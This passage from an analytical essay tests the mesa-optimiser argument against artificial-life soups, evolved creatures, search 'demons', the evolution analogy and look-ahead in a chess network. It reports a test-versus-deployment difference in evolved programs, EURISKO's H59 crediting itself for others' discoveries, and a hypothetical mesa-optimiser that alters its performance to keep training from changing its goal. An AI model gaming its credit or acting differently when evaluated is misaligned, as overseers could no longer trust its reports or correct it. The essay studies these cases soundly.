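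Another reader doubted that such a program would have one identifiable objective. People can apply broad abilities in unfamiliar circumstances, but someone who plans to have a family may later choose a life of public service, and it is hard to name one thing that this person was pursuing all along. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote to their paper that they assume search brings enough structure for coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

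The objection leaves premise 2 mostly intact, because that premise requires only that programs choose by expected consequences to some degree, and the toy model gives a reason why they would in varied environments. The objection is a bigger problem for premise 4. A program's goal can correlate with what the process selected only if the program has something stable enough to call a goal. If its aims shift with circumstances, as the person's did in the example, its operators would learn even less from observing it in training about what it will do afterwards.

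## Self-copying programs that arise by chance and evolve

An engineer can easily satisfy Premise 1 with a script that scores a thousand programs and keeps the best ten. It is less clear whether selection would start without anyone scoring the programs, or what kind of program it would favour. Researchers in artificial life, which studies lifelike processes in computers, have worked on both questions since about 1990. Many of their programs are short enough that a person can read every instruction in a surviving program and check whether anything in it resembles a plan.

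### Tierra and Avida

The best-known early system is Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray filled with short self-copying programs. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their raw material. Mutation produces variants that compete for both. Ray wrote the first organisms by hand instead of waiting for a self-copying program to arise by chance (Ray, 1991). Their descendants evolved behaviors that he had not written, which *Ecological Evolution* (Ray, 1996) lists as parasitism, immunity, cooperation and cheating. A parasite here is a program that exploits another program's code or processor time.

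Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they added a bonus for useful work. A program that adds two numbers, for example, gets extra processor time and so copies itself faster. Avida also starts from a copier that a person designed. The ancestor in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* has 100 instructions. About 15 of them do the copying, and the other 85 do nothing until mutation gives them a function. Each new copy overwrites a neighbour, so programs that copy slowly die out. Adami recalls in *Digital Evolution* that his team would leave an early version of Avida running overnight and find in the morning that a bug had made the programs evolve in a strange direction.

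Tierra and Avida show that programs evolve once they can copy themselves, but not how likely self-copying is to arise. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits John Koza with noticing that a random search through Lisp programs can find self-replicators. Most later systems still had copying built in.

### A soup of random programs

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, left out the ancestor. Their main experiment goes as follows.

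1. Fill 131,072 programs with random bytes, 64 bytes in each.
2. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end.
3. Run the joined 128 bytes as one program, until it ends or has read 8,192 characters.
4. Cut the result in half and put both halves back in the soup, whatever they now contain.
5. Repeat with other pairs. In most runs, also change 0.024% of the bytes at random in each round.

The programs are written in BFF, a language with ten instructions that the researchers adapted from Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. The instructions move two markers along the bytes, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one marker to the other, and repeat a stretch of code. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions, so a random 64-byte program contains two or three instructions on average. Instructions and data share the same memory, so a running program can rewrite itself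 and its partner.

No step scores the programs, but if one happens to write itself over its partner, the soup then has two copies, and each can do the same to its next partner. One replicator from these runs is a short loop that copies a byte, moves one marker right and the other left, and starts again. The copy comes out backwards but still works because the instructions read the same in both directions.

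To detect a takeover, the researchers measured the information per byte, counting each byte separately, and subtracted the length per byte after compression. The difference is close to zero in random data, which doesn't compress. It is large in a soup of near-identical programs, because the bytes within each program vary but the soup as a whole compresses to almost nothing. By this measure, replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Switching off random mutation had little effect.

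Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 rounds, so lucky starting bytes don't explain the result. Even when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted a replicator they had written by hand, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time, partly because a partner that comes first in the pair can destroy it before it runs. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

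They also tracked the origin of every byte in a single run. The first replicator appeared in round 2,355 and could not tolerate zeros in the code around it. Zeros then spread through the soup until a different family of replicators took over. So selection replaced one way of copying with another, although nobody had defined what counted as better.

Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. Replicators also arose in the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator that the researchers could write takes 60 bytes, and a variant of the language allows one of 25 bytes. Planted replicators often took over in both languages.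 Replicators were therefore possible and would have spread, but none arose by chance, which illustrates the gap between premises 2 and 3.

### How hard a replicator is to find

Two of the same researchers took part in a re-examination in July 2026. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, noted that the compression measure detects a replicator only after it has spread, so they wrote a test for single programs. The test joins a program to random bytes, runs the pair, joins the resulting copy to new random bytes, and continues for five generations in several separate chains. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes come out consistently.

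With this test, they found that the soup goes through about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appears. They then generated programs at random without the soup. In some trials they made every program from scratch, and in others they repeatedly changed about one byte in a hundred, close to the rate at which programs in the soup change each other. The table gives the average number of programs tested before the first replicator.

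| Source of the random bytes | New programs each time | Changing 1 byte in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| The mix that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other values | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two markers exactly one program's length apart, so that copying starts in the right place. With that mix, random sampling needs about 53 times fewer programs than the soup. (Knierim and colleagues give the factor as 25, which fits their figures only if one counts the soup's interactions, each of which involves two programs.)

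Interaction still helps discovery. The soup is nearly six times faster than sampling with all values equally likely, and almost 90 times faster than changing bytes at random at a similar rate. But a crude guess about which bytes are useful does better than the soup, so interaction is not an especially powerful way to search. Finding a one-in-29-million program takes about 25 bits of selection, while finding a one-in-94,000 program takes about 16.5. The researchers supplied the other 8 bits or so when they chose the mix of bytes. The selection needed depends on the starting pool, as it does for the engineer who picks from students' programs instead of random ones.

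Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators must form from smaller pieces that earlier programs copied. They cancelled any interaction that combined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. Even when the rules forbade all copying between programs, so that bytes could change only by adding or subtracting one, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million rounds.

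Interaction therefore explains how replicators take over much better than it explains how the first one appears. A replicator in the soup can spread by overwriting its neighbours, which it can't do in a list of random programs. This supports a strong form of premise 1, since selection can begin among programs even when nobody set out to create it. But this requires an environment that, like the soup, runs every program and lets each one write over its partner, whereas an ordinary operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory. It also requires a language in which a replicator is short, because a longer one is much less likely to arise by chance.

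### Programs that copy themselves and do arithmetic

In a soup without tasks, a program that only copies itself can do as well as any other. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They started with 2¹⁹ (524,288) Z80 programs of 32 random bytes each, divided among 32 grids. Each grid had its own polynomial to calculate, from simple ones such as *n* + 1 to cubics such as *n*³ + *n*² + *n*. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so even *n*² requires a loop of additions.

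Before a program interacts with a partner, it takes a test. The researchers put a number from 0 to 15 in one of the processor's storage slots, run the program alone for up to 512 steps, and read the answer from another slot. A program that fails on any of three numbers interacts with probability 0.3. One that passes interacts with probability

p = 1 − C × k/512,

where *k* is the average number of steps it used and *C* is a charge for running time, normally 0.3. Interaction works as in the earlier soup: join, run, split. Passing the test doesn't copy a program, so a perfect calculator that can't copy itself will sooner or later disappear under a neighbour that can.

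As replicators appeared and spread, the number of solved tasks fell. The early replicators consisted of pairs of instructions that load two bytes and push them into the partner's memory. Without a loop, copying 32 bytes takes 16 such pairs, which fill the whole program and leave no room for arithmetic. They were later replaced by replicators based on LDIR, the Z80's block-copy instruction, which can be as short as four bytes. The number of solved tasks recovered and then grew, because a program could now both copy itself and calculate.

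The switch to LDIR happened even without tasks, though more slowly. Compact replicators have an advantage even when only copying matters, because a random change to one of a program's 32 bytes hits one of the four they need only one time in eight. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and all its close relatives except LDD, which copies a single byte, programs evolved that copied themselves by running LDD in a loop. The tasks made a bigger difference this time. Without them, the new replicators had not finished taking over after ten million rounds. So the tasks affected how programs copied themselves, although they tested only arithmetic.

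At the normal penalty for running time, a program that gives the right answer but runs for all 512 steps interacts with probability 0.7, compared with 0.99 for one that stops after 15 steps. At a penalty of 0.7, the highest in the experiment, a correct program that runs for all 512 steps does no better than one that fails. As one would expect, programs evolved to halt once they had an answer, and this tendency was stronger at higher penalties.

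A minority also behaved differently in the test than in interactions. The slot that holds the input is above zero in 15 of 16 tests, but the researchers always set it to zero for interactions. Some programs evolved to use this difference to halt only during tests. Others skipped the copying step in the test, where it wastes time, and carried it out during interactions. In two of these programs, the same bytes serve as part of a harmless loading instruction or as the copy instruction, depending on where the processor starts reading. Skipping the copy saves at most 46 steps, which at the normal penalty adds less than three percentage points to the chance of interacting. That was evidently enough for selection to keep this behavior in some lineages.

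These programs respond to the number in the slot, not to the fact that someone is testing them. If the researchers had put a nonzero number there during interactions, the programs that skip copying would have kept skipping it, and their lineages would have died out. They have no way to learn what their response leads to, so they fail the test of Kenton and colleagues, as the thermostat does. Their behaviour still matters to anyone who evaluates programs, because a program can act differently when it is being tested without having any goal or any model of the tester.

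### Why isolated populations failed

Cicala and colleagues normally let 5% of pairings take a partner from anywhere in the population. When they cut the grids off from each other, the programs solved only linear tasks. They then gave each task its own population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as a single grid holds. Together, these isolated populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks.

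Partial credit for nearly correct answers didn't help, probably because a program's answers can get closer to *n*³ while its code remains many changes away from code that calculates *n*³.

With 5% mixing, programs that had evolved on easier tasks could spread to harder ones and serve as starting points. Much heavier mixing made the hard tasks less likely to be solved. The order of tasks also mattered. An obvious hand-made sequence beginning *n*, *n*², *n*³ did poorly. A sequence based on the ancestry of successful programs, beginning 2*n*, *n*² + *n*, 2*n*² + *n*, did markedly better on quadratics and cubics. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge that tracing ancestry can't prove where each piece of code came from, but the better results suggest that it identified tasks whose solutions helped programs solve harder ones.

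This matters for premise 3 because it means reachability depends on more than the amount of optimisation pressure. The same number of programs under a similar scoring rule could reach a cubic or get stuck on straight lines, depending on the neighbours' tasks. In an extended version with 64 grids, one program evolved to calculate *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n* in 32 bytes, using a nested method equivalent to *n*(1 + *n*(1 + *n*⁴)). Changing one byte by hand turned it into a program for a polynomial of degree 14.

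The experiment also shows that having to copy themselves makes programs worse at solving problems. When the simulator did the copying, average success rates on quadratics were above 96%, compared with roughly 50–60% when programs had to copy themselves. For cubics the rates were 21–31% and 4–7%. Programs that copied themselves reached their solutions by more varied routes, but an engineer who just wants solutions has a good reason to do the copying from outside, as training algorithms and most evolutionary searches do. The resulting programs need no copying code of their own.

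### Simulated creatures with evolved networks

A program that calculates polynomials has little opportunity to pursue a goal. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved small neural networks that control creatures on a grid. The largest worlds have over a million squares, and populations can exceed 60,000. A creature needs water, energy and biomass, and it can move, eat, attack or reproduce. Creatures are not scored. One with enough resources can use the built-in reproduction action to produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its network.

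One world had a beach next to water. In a typical run where the creatures could sense only their own state and the square they stood on, some wandered onto land, failed to find their way back, and died there. Their biomass stayed on the beach, so the water ran short of biomass, and the last creature died after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run where the creatures also had a compass, after about 150,000 steps some began to walk inland, eat what the dead had left, and return to the water. They cleared the beach, and the population lasted for the full two million steps. With a compass, this behaviour evolved in every run on grids of 256 by 256 squares or larger, but less reliably on smaller ones.

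A creature that crosses dry land for food and returns before it dies of thirst could be following a fixed rule: walk one way when carrying plenty of water, and the other way when running low. The trip may look goal-directed to a casual observer, but the creature's network has no memory, so it can't store a route or compare two plans over several steps. Results in other landscapes fit the fixed-rule explanation. Creatures with a compass survived in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. They died out in two of four runs around a lake and one of four beside a channel, where no such simple rule works. Bejjani and colleagues suggest this explanation for the difference.

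A creature's network also doesn't change during its life, so if someone reversed the compass, creatures would walk the wrong way and die, much as bacteria would keep swimming towards a slow poison. Creatures with vision attacked less often than blind ones, and about 75% of their attacks killed. However, blind creatures sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently because they gathered in crowds, so accurate attacks aren't clear evidence of hunting. The project's leader, Aaron Walsman, told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that we don't yet know what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird.

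Memory would remove one obstacle. In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) evolved creatures whose networks have memory, in a simulated world with robots that the creatures can program. In one run, the creatures and robots made diagonal strips of land more fertile and travelled along them, until the pattern collapsed. Results varied widely with the starting conditions. Lu and colleagues measured energy use, changes to the land, and how strongly messages affected actions. These measurements can't distinguish a creature that improves the soil because it expects food from one that inherited the habit from parents who happened to eat well.

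## Patterns that exploit an imperfect search

The self-copying programs in the soup spread without anyone scoring them, while a mesa-optimiser would spread because it scores well. In an intermediate case, a search has a target, but something inside the search grows by exploiting how the search moves, even if this makes the search do worse on its target. This can produce unwanted results without premise 2, because what grows doesn't have to do better by the search's own standard.

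Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) illustrates the idea by comparing gradient descent to a ball rolling down a hilly surface in many dimensions. The ball responds only to the slope directly beneath it, so a low ridge can keep it away from a deep drop on the other side. Where two ridges would push it in different directions, it follows one and leaves the other. Over a long descent, the ball tends to end up among ridges that steer it effectively, either because they are tall or because they lead it away from competing ridges. If following a ridge also makes that ridge taller, the effect reinforces itself. Wentworth imagines the ball finishing in a winding, almost level trench with high walls. He claims that a second selection process has started, this one among ridges, and that it works against the first by slowing the descent.

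A reader complained that the story doesn't explain why ridges should start weak and get stronger. Wentworth revised it, but said he didn't know which features of the surface to emphasise because he lacked a good mathematical description. His real-world cases have clearer mechanisms.

### Enzymes, biased genes and managers

A mixture of chemicals tends towards states of lower free energy, which is roughly the energy still available to do work. Many changes in that direction must first cross an energy barrier, which is why sugar can sit in a jar of air for years without burning. Early in the history of life, some chemicals happened to raise or lower barriers in ways that produced more of the same chemicals, and that feedback led to natural selection. Wentworth considers evolution a second optimiser, often directly opposed to the tendency towards lower free energy, because living things store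 free energy to use later on reactions that benefit them.

Normally, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of reaching any one offspring, so a variant spreads by helping its carriers reproduce. Some variants bias this chance in their own favor, which biologists call meiotic drive. Suppose animals with one copy of such a variant leave 80 offspring for every 100 that other animals leave, but pass the variant on to 95% of them. That makes 76 copies, compared with 50 for an ordinary gene in a healthy animal, so the variant spreads even though it makes the animals worse at reproducing.

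*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reviews real examples. Male house mice with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t*-haplotype pass it to 90–100% of their offspring. Yet only 0–30% of the mice in a population carry it, because two copies kill or sterilise the animal. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so over 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this because another gene, which arose from a copy of the first, switches it off. Wentworth mentions that a gene favouring male offspring could drive a species to extinction. A reader replied that selection should favour females as they become rarer, then found that the argument can work if the gene is on the Y chromosome, which only males carry. But the story of the ball leaves out limits on the exploit,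 such as the harm to mice with two copies and the suppressor gene in flies.

Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, argues in *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) that the main safeguard is recombination, the shuffling of genes between generations. A gene that may be combined with different genes in the next generation does best, in the long run, by helping to build a fit organism. The *t*-haplotype fits her argument because five reversed segments of chromosome protect it from shuffling, as Presgraves and colleagues report. Elmore sees no direct equivalent of recombination in gradient descent. A commenter suggested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but thought it might also lead an unwanted pattern to develop spare copies.

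Wentworth's last case is a company that tries things and keeps what makes money. Its managers choose actions that look good, and some of those actions, such as changing how the company evaluates managers, make appearances an even less reliable guide to profit. This familiar problem explains little about where agents come from, because the managers were agents before the feedback began.

### The rule that credited itself

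EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built at Stanford in the early 1980s, comes closer to the concern about AI. It was designed to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields ranging from circuit design to a war game with spaceships. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored each heuristic as a record with labelled slots, including one for its creator and one for its Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics could examine and rewrite one another, and EURISKO favoured those with higher Worth when choosing among otherwise similar ones.

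One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not at first see why. They then found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that H59 did nothing useful. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not modify.

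H59 clearly exploited the search, but it is less clear that it was part of a second selection process. The reader who suggested EURISKO to Wentworth as an example later doubted that it qualified, and guessed that the program would have kept inserting H59's name forever. A second selection process would have needed several self-crediting rules, with EURISKO keeping those that collected the most credit. EURISKO might have developed such a process, since it made variants of its heuristics and recorded their performance, but the known case involves a single rule, which Lenat stopped.

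### A ball among repeating hills

In February 2020 another forum user tried to produce the effect with gradient descent on a fairly simple function. The model is known as "tessellating hills", and the quantity to minimise is

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼ · splotchⱼ(x),

where the sum runs over 16 side dimensions. The term −x₀ makes a steady slope towards larger x₀, which stands for the intended target. Each "splotch" is a fixed pattern of hills, built from five random waves, that repeats every 2π in every direction. The coordinate xⱼ sets the weight of pattern *j*. Since ε is only 0.0025, moving one full period along x₇ changes the weight of pattern 7 by 0.016, and neighbouring hills look almost identical. After ten periods the change is 0.16. The ball starts with every coordinate at zero. Each step takes it 0.2 downhill, however steep the slope, and adds a random nudge of about the same length.

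Until about step 2,500, x₀ increases steadily while the side coordinates wander. The hills have no height at the starting point and stay low nearby, so the slope along x₀ determines most of the movement. Random nudges alone would typically carry each side coordinate about 2.4 from zero by the end of this phase. With side coordinates of that size, the hills' combined sideways slope is about 0.3 by a rough calculation, compared with a forward slope of 1.

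Between steps 2,500 and 4,000 a combination of patterns takes over. Suppose pattern 7 has a ridge that runs diagonally to x₀. A ball moving forwards slides along the ridge, which takes x₇ further from zero. Pattern 7 then has more weight, so its ridge is higher and turns more of the forward motion sideways. A pattern that pushes the ball along some other coordinate doesn't strengthen itself this way. Every downhill step has the same length, so the ball moves less far forwards when part of the step is sideways. In a valley at 45° to x₀, a step of 0.2 increases x₀ by only 0.14.

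From about step 4,000 the ball stops making progress. One diagonal valley would slow it without trapping it, but several strong patterns that cross can form a closed hollow. For the ball to come to rest, the hills must slope backwards along x₀ as steeply as the first term slopes forwards:

ε Σ xⱼ · (slope of splotchⱼ along x₀) = 1.

If four patterns each have a slope of 5 at the same place, their coordinates need to reach 20, because 0.0025 × 4 × 20 × 5 = 1. Near the start, the weights are far too small for this. Once the ball is in a hollow, noise will seldom free it, because the nudges change direction each time while the downhill push keeps pointing to the bottom.

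The hills vary along x₀ too, so they can cancel the forward slope and stop x₀ from increasing, as one reader pointed out and the equation shows. Another reader suspected that the fixed step length was the cause, and it probably does make the slowdown in the middle phase sharper.

### Competition or snagging

Optimisers have long been known to get stuck in local optima, hollows that are not the lowest point on the surface, and several readers asked whether a "demon" is just one of these. Wentworth conceded that the trench is no different in itself from an ordinary crater. He cares about whether a process compares hollows and favours some over others. This can happen only where a bump that steers the ball now will tend to steer it later, so he would not expect it on a surface of pure noise.

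The evidence that the hills compete is weak. The original charts show a single run, and another user later got the same behaviour with only one side dimension and ε raised to 0.10. The model's creator worried that this ruled out selection, but was reassured after finding other random seeds, such as 1725, where no pattern took over. The other user was not convinced. With seed 1725, the ridges happened to lie exactly across the ball's path, so they could not deflect it sideways, and progress still dropped sharply after about 15,000 steps in a longer run. Perhaps the ball just gets caught on the first slanting ridge it meets.

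That objection seems right. A model with one side dimension has only one pattern, which has nothing to compete with but still takes over. This suggests that self-reinforcement is enough for a takeover. Showing competition would require many runs of the 16-pattern version, to check whether the patterns that take over are the ones that steer best or just the ones the ball met first.

The feedback is also built in, because the formula multiplies each pattern by its own coordinate. A reader pointed out that in a natural problem this would have to arise by chance, or the patterns would have to be sophisticated enough to detect what strengthens them. The creator agreed that the model was "pretty contrived" and said it shed little light on how common the effect is. Real networks also have far more than 17 dimensions, and local minima are harder to find when there are more directions that could lead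 downhill. Somebody reran the model with 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 steps and thought the ball was heading into a minimum, but was unsure whether the settings still made sense at that size. One informal run can't settle this, and nobody in these discussions gave an example from ordinary neural-network training.

Even if such patterns arise in training, they may do little harm. One of Wentworth's readers noted that an algorithm can go back to an earlier checkpoint or restart from a random point, so a pattern can delay it but can't trap it permanently. A company or an animal has no checkpoint, and loses real resources to whatever exploits it. In response to suggestions of better search methods, Wentworth said he expected the problem in any imperfect optimiser, in a form that depends on what information the optimiser uses. Restarting also requires somebody to recognise that the search has gone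 wrong, and a stall caused by a self-reinforcing pattern could look much like an ordinary plateau.

### What would make such a pattern an agent

Wentworth says he is agnostic about how intelligent his demons are. Paul Christiano used the older word, "daemon", in a stronger sense in *Open question* (2018). His daemon is a predictor with aims of its own. It may predict well because it has realised that only good predictors survive, and it might stop when conditions change. He did not know whether this was a real problem. *Genes did misalignment first* similarly separates an agentic case from a passive one in trained networks. In Elmore's agentic case, a mesa-optimiser works out how training might change its goal and alters its performance to prevent that. In her passive case, some circuits last only because they happen to resist updates, for example because disturbing them makes the network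 perform worse. She speculates that passive circuits could recruit agentic parts of the same model, but gives no example.

To become agent-like, a pattern would have to choose how it influences the search by predicting how the search will respond. A ridge made of five fixed waves can't do that, because it has nowhere to store a prediction. A circuit in a large network might have room for one, but something would also have to vary these patterns and keep the ones whose predictions helped them last. The chemical case eventually led to animals that plan, but only through natural selection acting on organisms over a very long time.

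The test that Kenton and colleagues use for agents separates the remaining cases from agents quite well. If someone changed the hills model so that moving along x₇ weakened pattern 7, the pattern's ridge would still deflect the ball in the same way, and so would flatten itself. A mouse with the *t*-haplotype would still disable the competing sperm even if that reduced the haplotype's share of offspring. If Lenat had made every credit for a discovery lower a heuristic's Worth, H59 would have kept adding its name to the credits until it reached the bottom of the list. Another of EURISKO's heuristics undermined itself in a similar way without any change to the rules. It was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, and because it was machine-made, it was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

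## From natural selection to trained networks

Natural selection eventually produced animals that plan, unlike a ridge on a surface or a self-crediting rule, which predict nothing. People who expect trained networks to become agents often point to this. Hubinger and colleagues draw the comparison too, but only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen, and they don't expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. It has since received a lot of scrutiny because the argument relies on it in two places: whether a training algorithm can find planners at all (the first half of premise 3), and what the planners will want (premise 4).

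### Who designs the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, splits the analogy into three claims about artificial general intelligence. The first is that an automated outer search finds an inner program. The second is that the outer search does most of the design work, so engineers don't know how the inner program works. The third is that the inner program is intelligent without further help from the outer search. All three hold for evolution and the brain, and the third holds because a person can answer a hard question without any further evolution. Byrnes doubts that all three will hold for AI.

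His main reason is that people, not automated searches, invented the learning algorithms that engineers use. He thinks automated design works best for programs, such as image classifiers, that are too complicated to write by hand and need so little computation that a search can run them millions of times. A learning algorithm meets neither condition, because it may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and it rests on a few general principles that people can work out.

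A search that copied evolution faithfully would also be limited by the number of trials it could run. It would start a learner from nothing, let it build up an understanding of the world, score it, alter it slightly and start again. Byrnes guesses that each trial would take at least weeks, and perhaps more than a year. If a project managed 50 trials and learned from each only whether the change had helped, it would collect at most 50 bits. That might be enough to tune a few settings, but hardly enough to design a new learning algorithm. By contrast, the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, used many gigabytes of information.

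Byrnes names one case in which the analogy would plausibly hold, where the outer search builds a program that starts out knowing a great deal and can then extend its knowledge indefinitely by itself. He thought this unlikely, partly because a program that already knows what is in a textbook gains little from being able to learn from it. His example was GPT-3, which he thought fitted part of the description. Language models have since moved closer to it. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, can work through an unfamiliar problem while its settings stay fixed. But it still doesn't quite fit Byrnes's description, because whatever it works out in one conversation is missing from the next unless somebody saves it or retrains the model.

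His argument is about learning algorithms, and it doesn't count against planning inside a trained network. A network that picks chess moves in a fraction of a second takes little compute to run but is far too complicated to write by hand, so it is the sort of program he would leave to an automated search. He says he has no idea whether human design or automated search would make a beneficial AI easier to build, and he expects very difficult problems with goals on both routes.

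### Learners that start from nothing

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a different part of the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many fields and the methods that kept its goals in line stop working. People who argue that this could happen often cite how quickly humans overtook other animals.

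Pope attributes that speed to a peculiarity of evolution. In most species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over, slightly changed. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while natural selection takes a single step. Humans avoided some of this loss once they could pass on learning through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

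AI developers never left a gap this large to be closed. They put most of their computing into one large training run, in which gradient descent adjusts the model directly. Some researchers have tried nesting one learner inside another. One such method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner learner than on the outer one, which is still far below a factor of a billion. A later paper got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner part.

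A shorter passage in Pope's essay is a stronger objection to premise 4. The usual story about contraceptives treats the distant past as training and the modern world as a new environment for the trained system. Pope replies that people go on learning throughout their lives, so prehistoric and modern humans are separate training runs of a similar learner. In the maze example, this is like training a new network on blue doors, rather than moving a network trained on red doors to a maze with blue ones. If two networks with different training behave differently, that is no evidence about how either would cope with a change.

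This seems mostly right, but modern contraceptives also reached adults who had grown up without them, and many of those adults adopted them quickly. They were still learning and had not started again from scratch.

### How much the human case is worth as evidence

Pope argues that a developer who wanted to repeat what happened with humans would have to deliberately create an inner optimiser, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer one, and leave it unsupervised. One critic replied that this asks for too close a match, because the developer's intentions make no difference and an inner optimiser only needs to be better at the tasks that matter, not a billion times stronger. Pope answered, correctly, that he had listed the conditions for the human mechanism to recur, not every way an AI could acquire bad goals.

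The critic's other objection is harder to dismiss. If civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people had consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened should be at least a little worrying.

Probability theory makes the disagreement precise. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that strong selection generally produces sudden leaps and stray goals. If the human outcome was certain under this hypothesis and had a 50% chance otherwise, observing it doubles the odds and raises the estimate from 20% to 33%. Pope thinks the human outcome was practically certain either way, because of how evolution acts on learners. If it had a 95% chance under the alternative, the estimate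 rises only to 20.8%.

So the value of the evidence depends on how completely Pope has explained the human case. Another critic thought his explanation was incomplete, because animals were passing on what they had learned, through teaching and imitation for example, long before human culture. A way round the bottleneck had therefore existed for ages without any comparable leap. Pope replied that those older channels were already at capacity, so they gave every generation the same head start, while culture let the head start grow. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole leap, and 95% looks overconfident.

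The contraception story has weaknesses. Foragers kept their families small without modern contraceptives, in part by killing or neglecting infants, and farmers, whose children were useful workers, had more. Besides sex, people want children for their own sake and want to look after them. People today may be weighing the same desires their ancestors did. This still fits premise 4, since evolution left people with a set of desires rather than a wish to spread their genes, but it makes the break with the past less dramatic than the story usually suggests. Natural selection also kept the behaviour of every other species with a brain mostly in line with reproduction.

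This leaves Hubinger and colleagues' modest claim that selection by results can produce a planner whose aims differ from the criterion used to select it. We can't estimate from the human case how often gradient descent would do this. Pope's account, if anything, is a reason to examine the details of training. If people's aims depend on what they learn from, a network's aims presumably do too, and developers change the training with every new model.

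### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers can examine the inside of a trained network to check whether gradient descent can find a planner. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) does this with Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine combines a network with a hand-written search through possible moves, but the paper studies the network alone. The network takes in a position, passes it once through 15 layers and gives a probability for every legal move. Without the search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

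Good moves alone don't prove look-ahead, because a network could recognise a promising shape on the board without considering what happens next. The researchers therefore began with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve, assuming that rules of thumb were enough to solve them. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move has no reason to give up the knight.

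Leela keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can use a test called activation patching to check whether h4 already matters when the network is choosing the knight move.

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it on an altered copy of the position, for instance with one piece removed. The alteration must change Leela's answer a lot and the weaker network's answer only a little.
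3. Run the puzzle again, but at one layer replace the values for one square with those from the altered copy.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the right move fall. For a move with probability *p*, these are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

At the tenth layer, replacing the values for the square where the player's next move will land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues looked at the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle. Replacing the values for the most influential of these lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

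They then looked for how information about the later move reaches the earlier one. A network of this type copies information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the later square to the earlier one, for example from h4 to g6. The strength of that link is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a far bigger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together.

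Other heads follow the way pieces move, and the researchers counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. For each type of piece, they stopped its heads from carrying information out of a square where a piece of that type was going to land. This lowered the log odds of the network's chosen move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. They also trained a simple formula to predict the player's next move from the network's internal values while the network was still choosing the current one. The formula was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of formula on a copy of the network with random settings.

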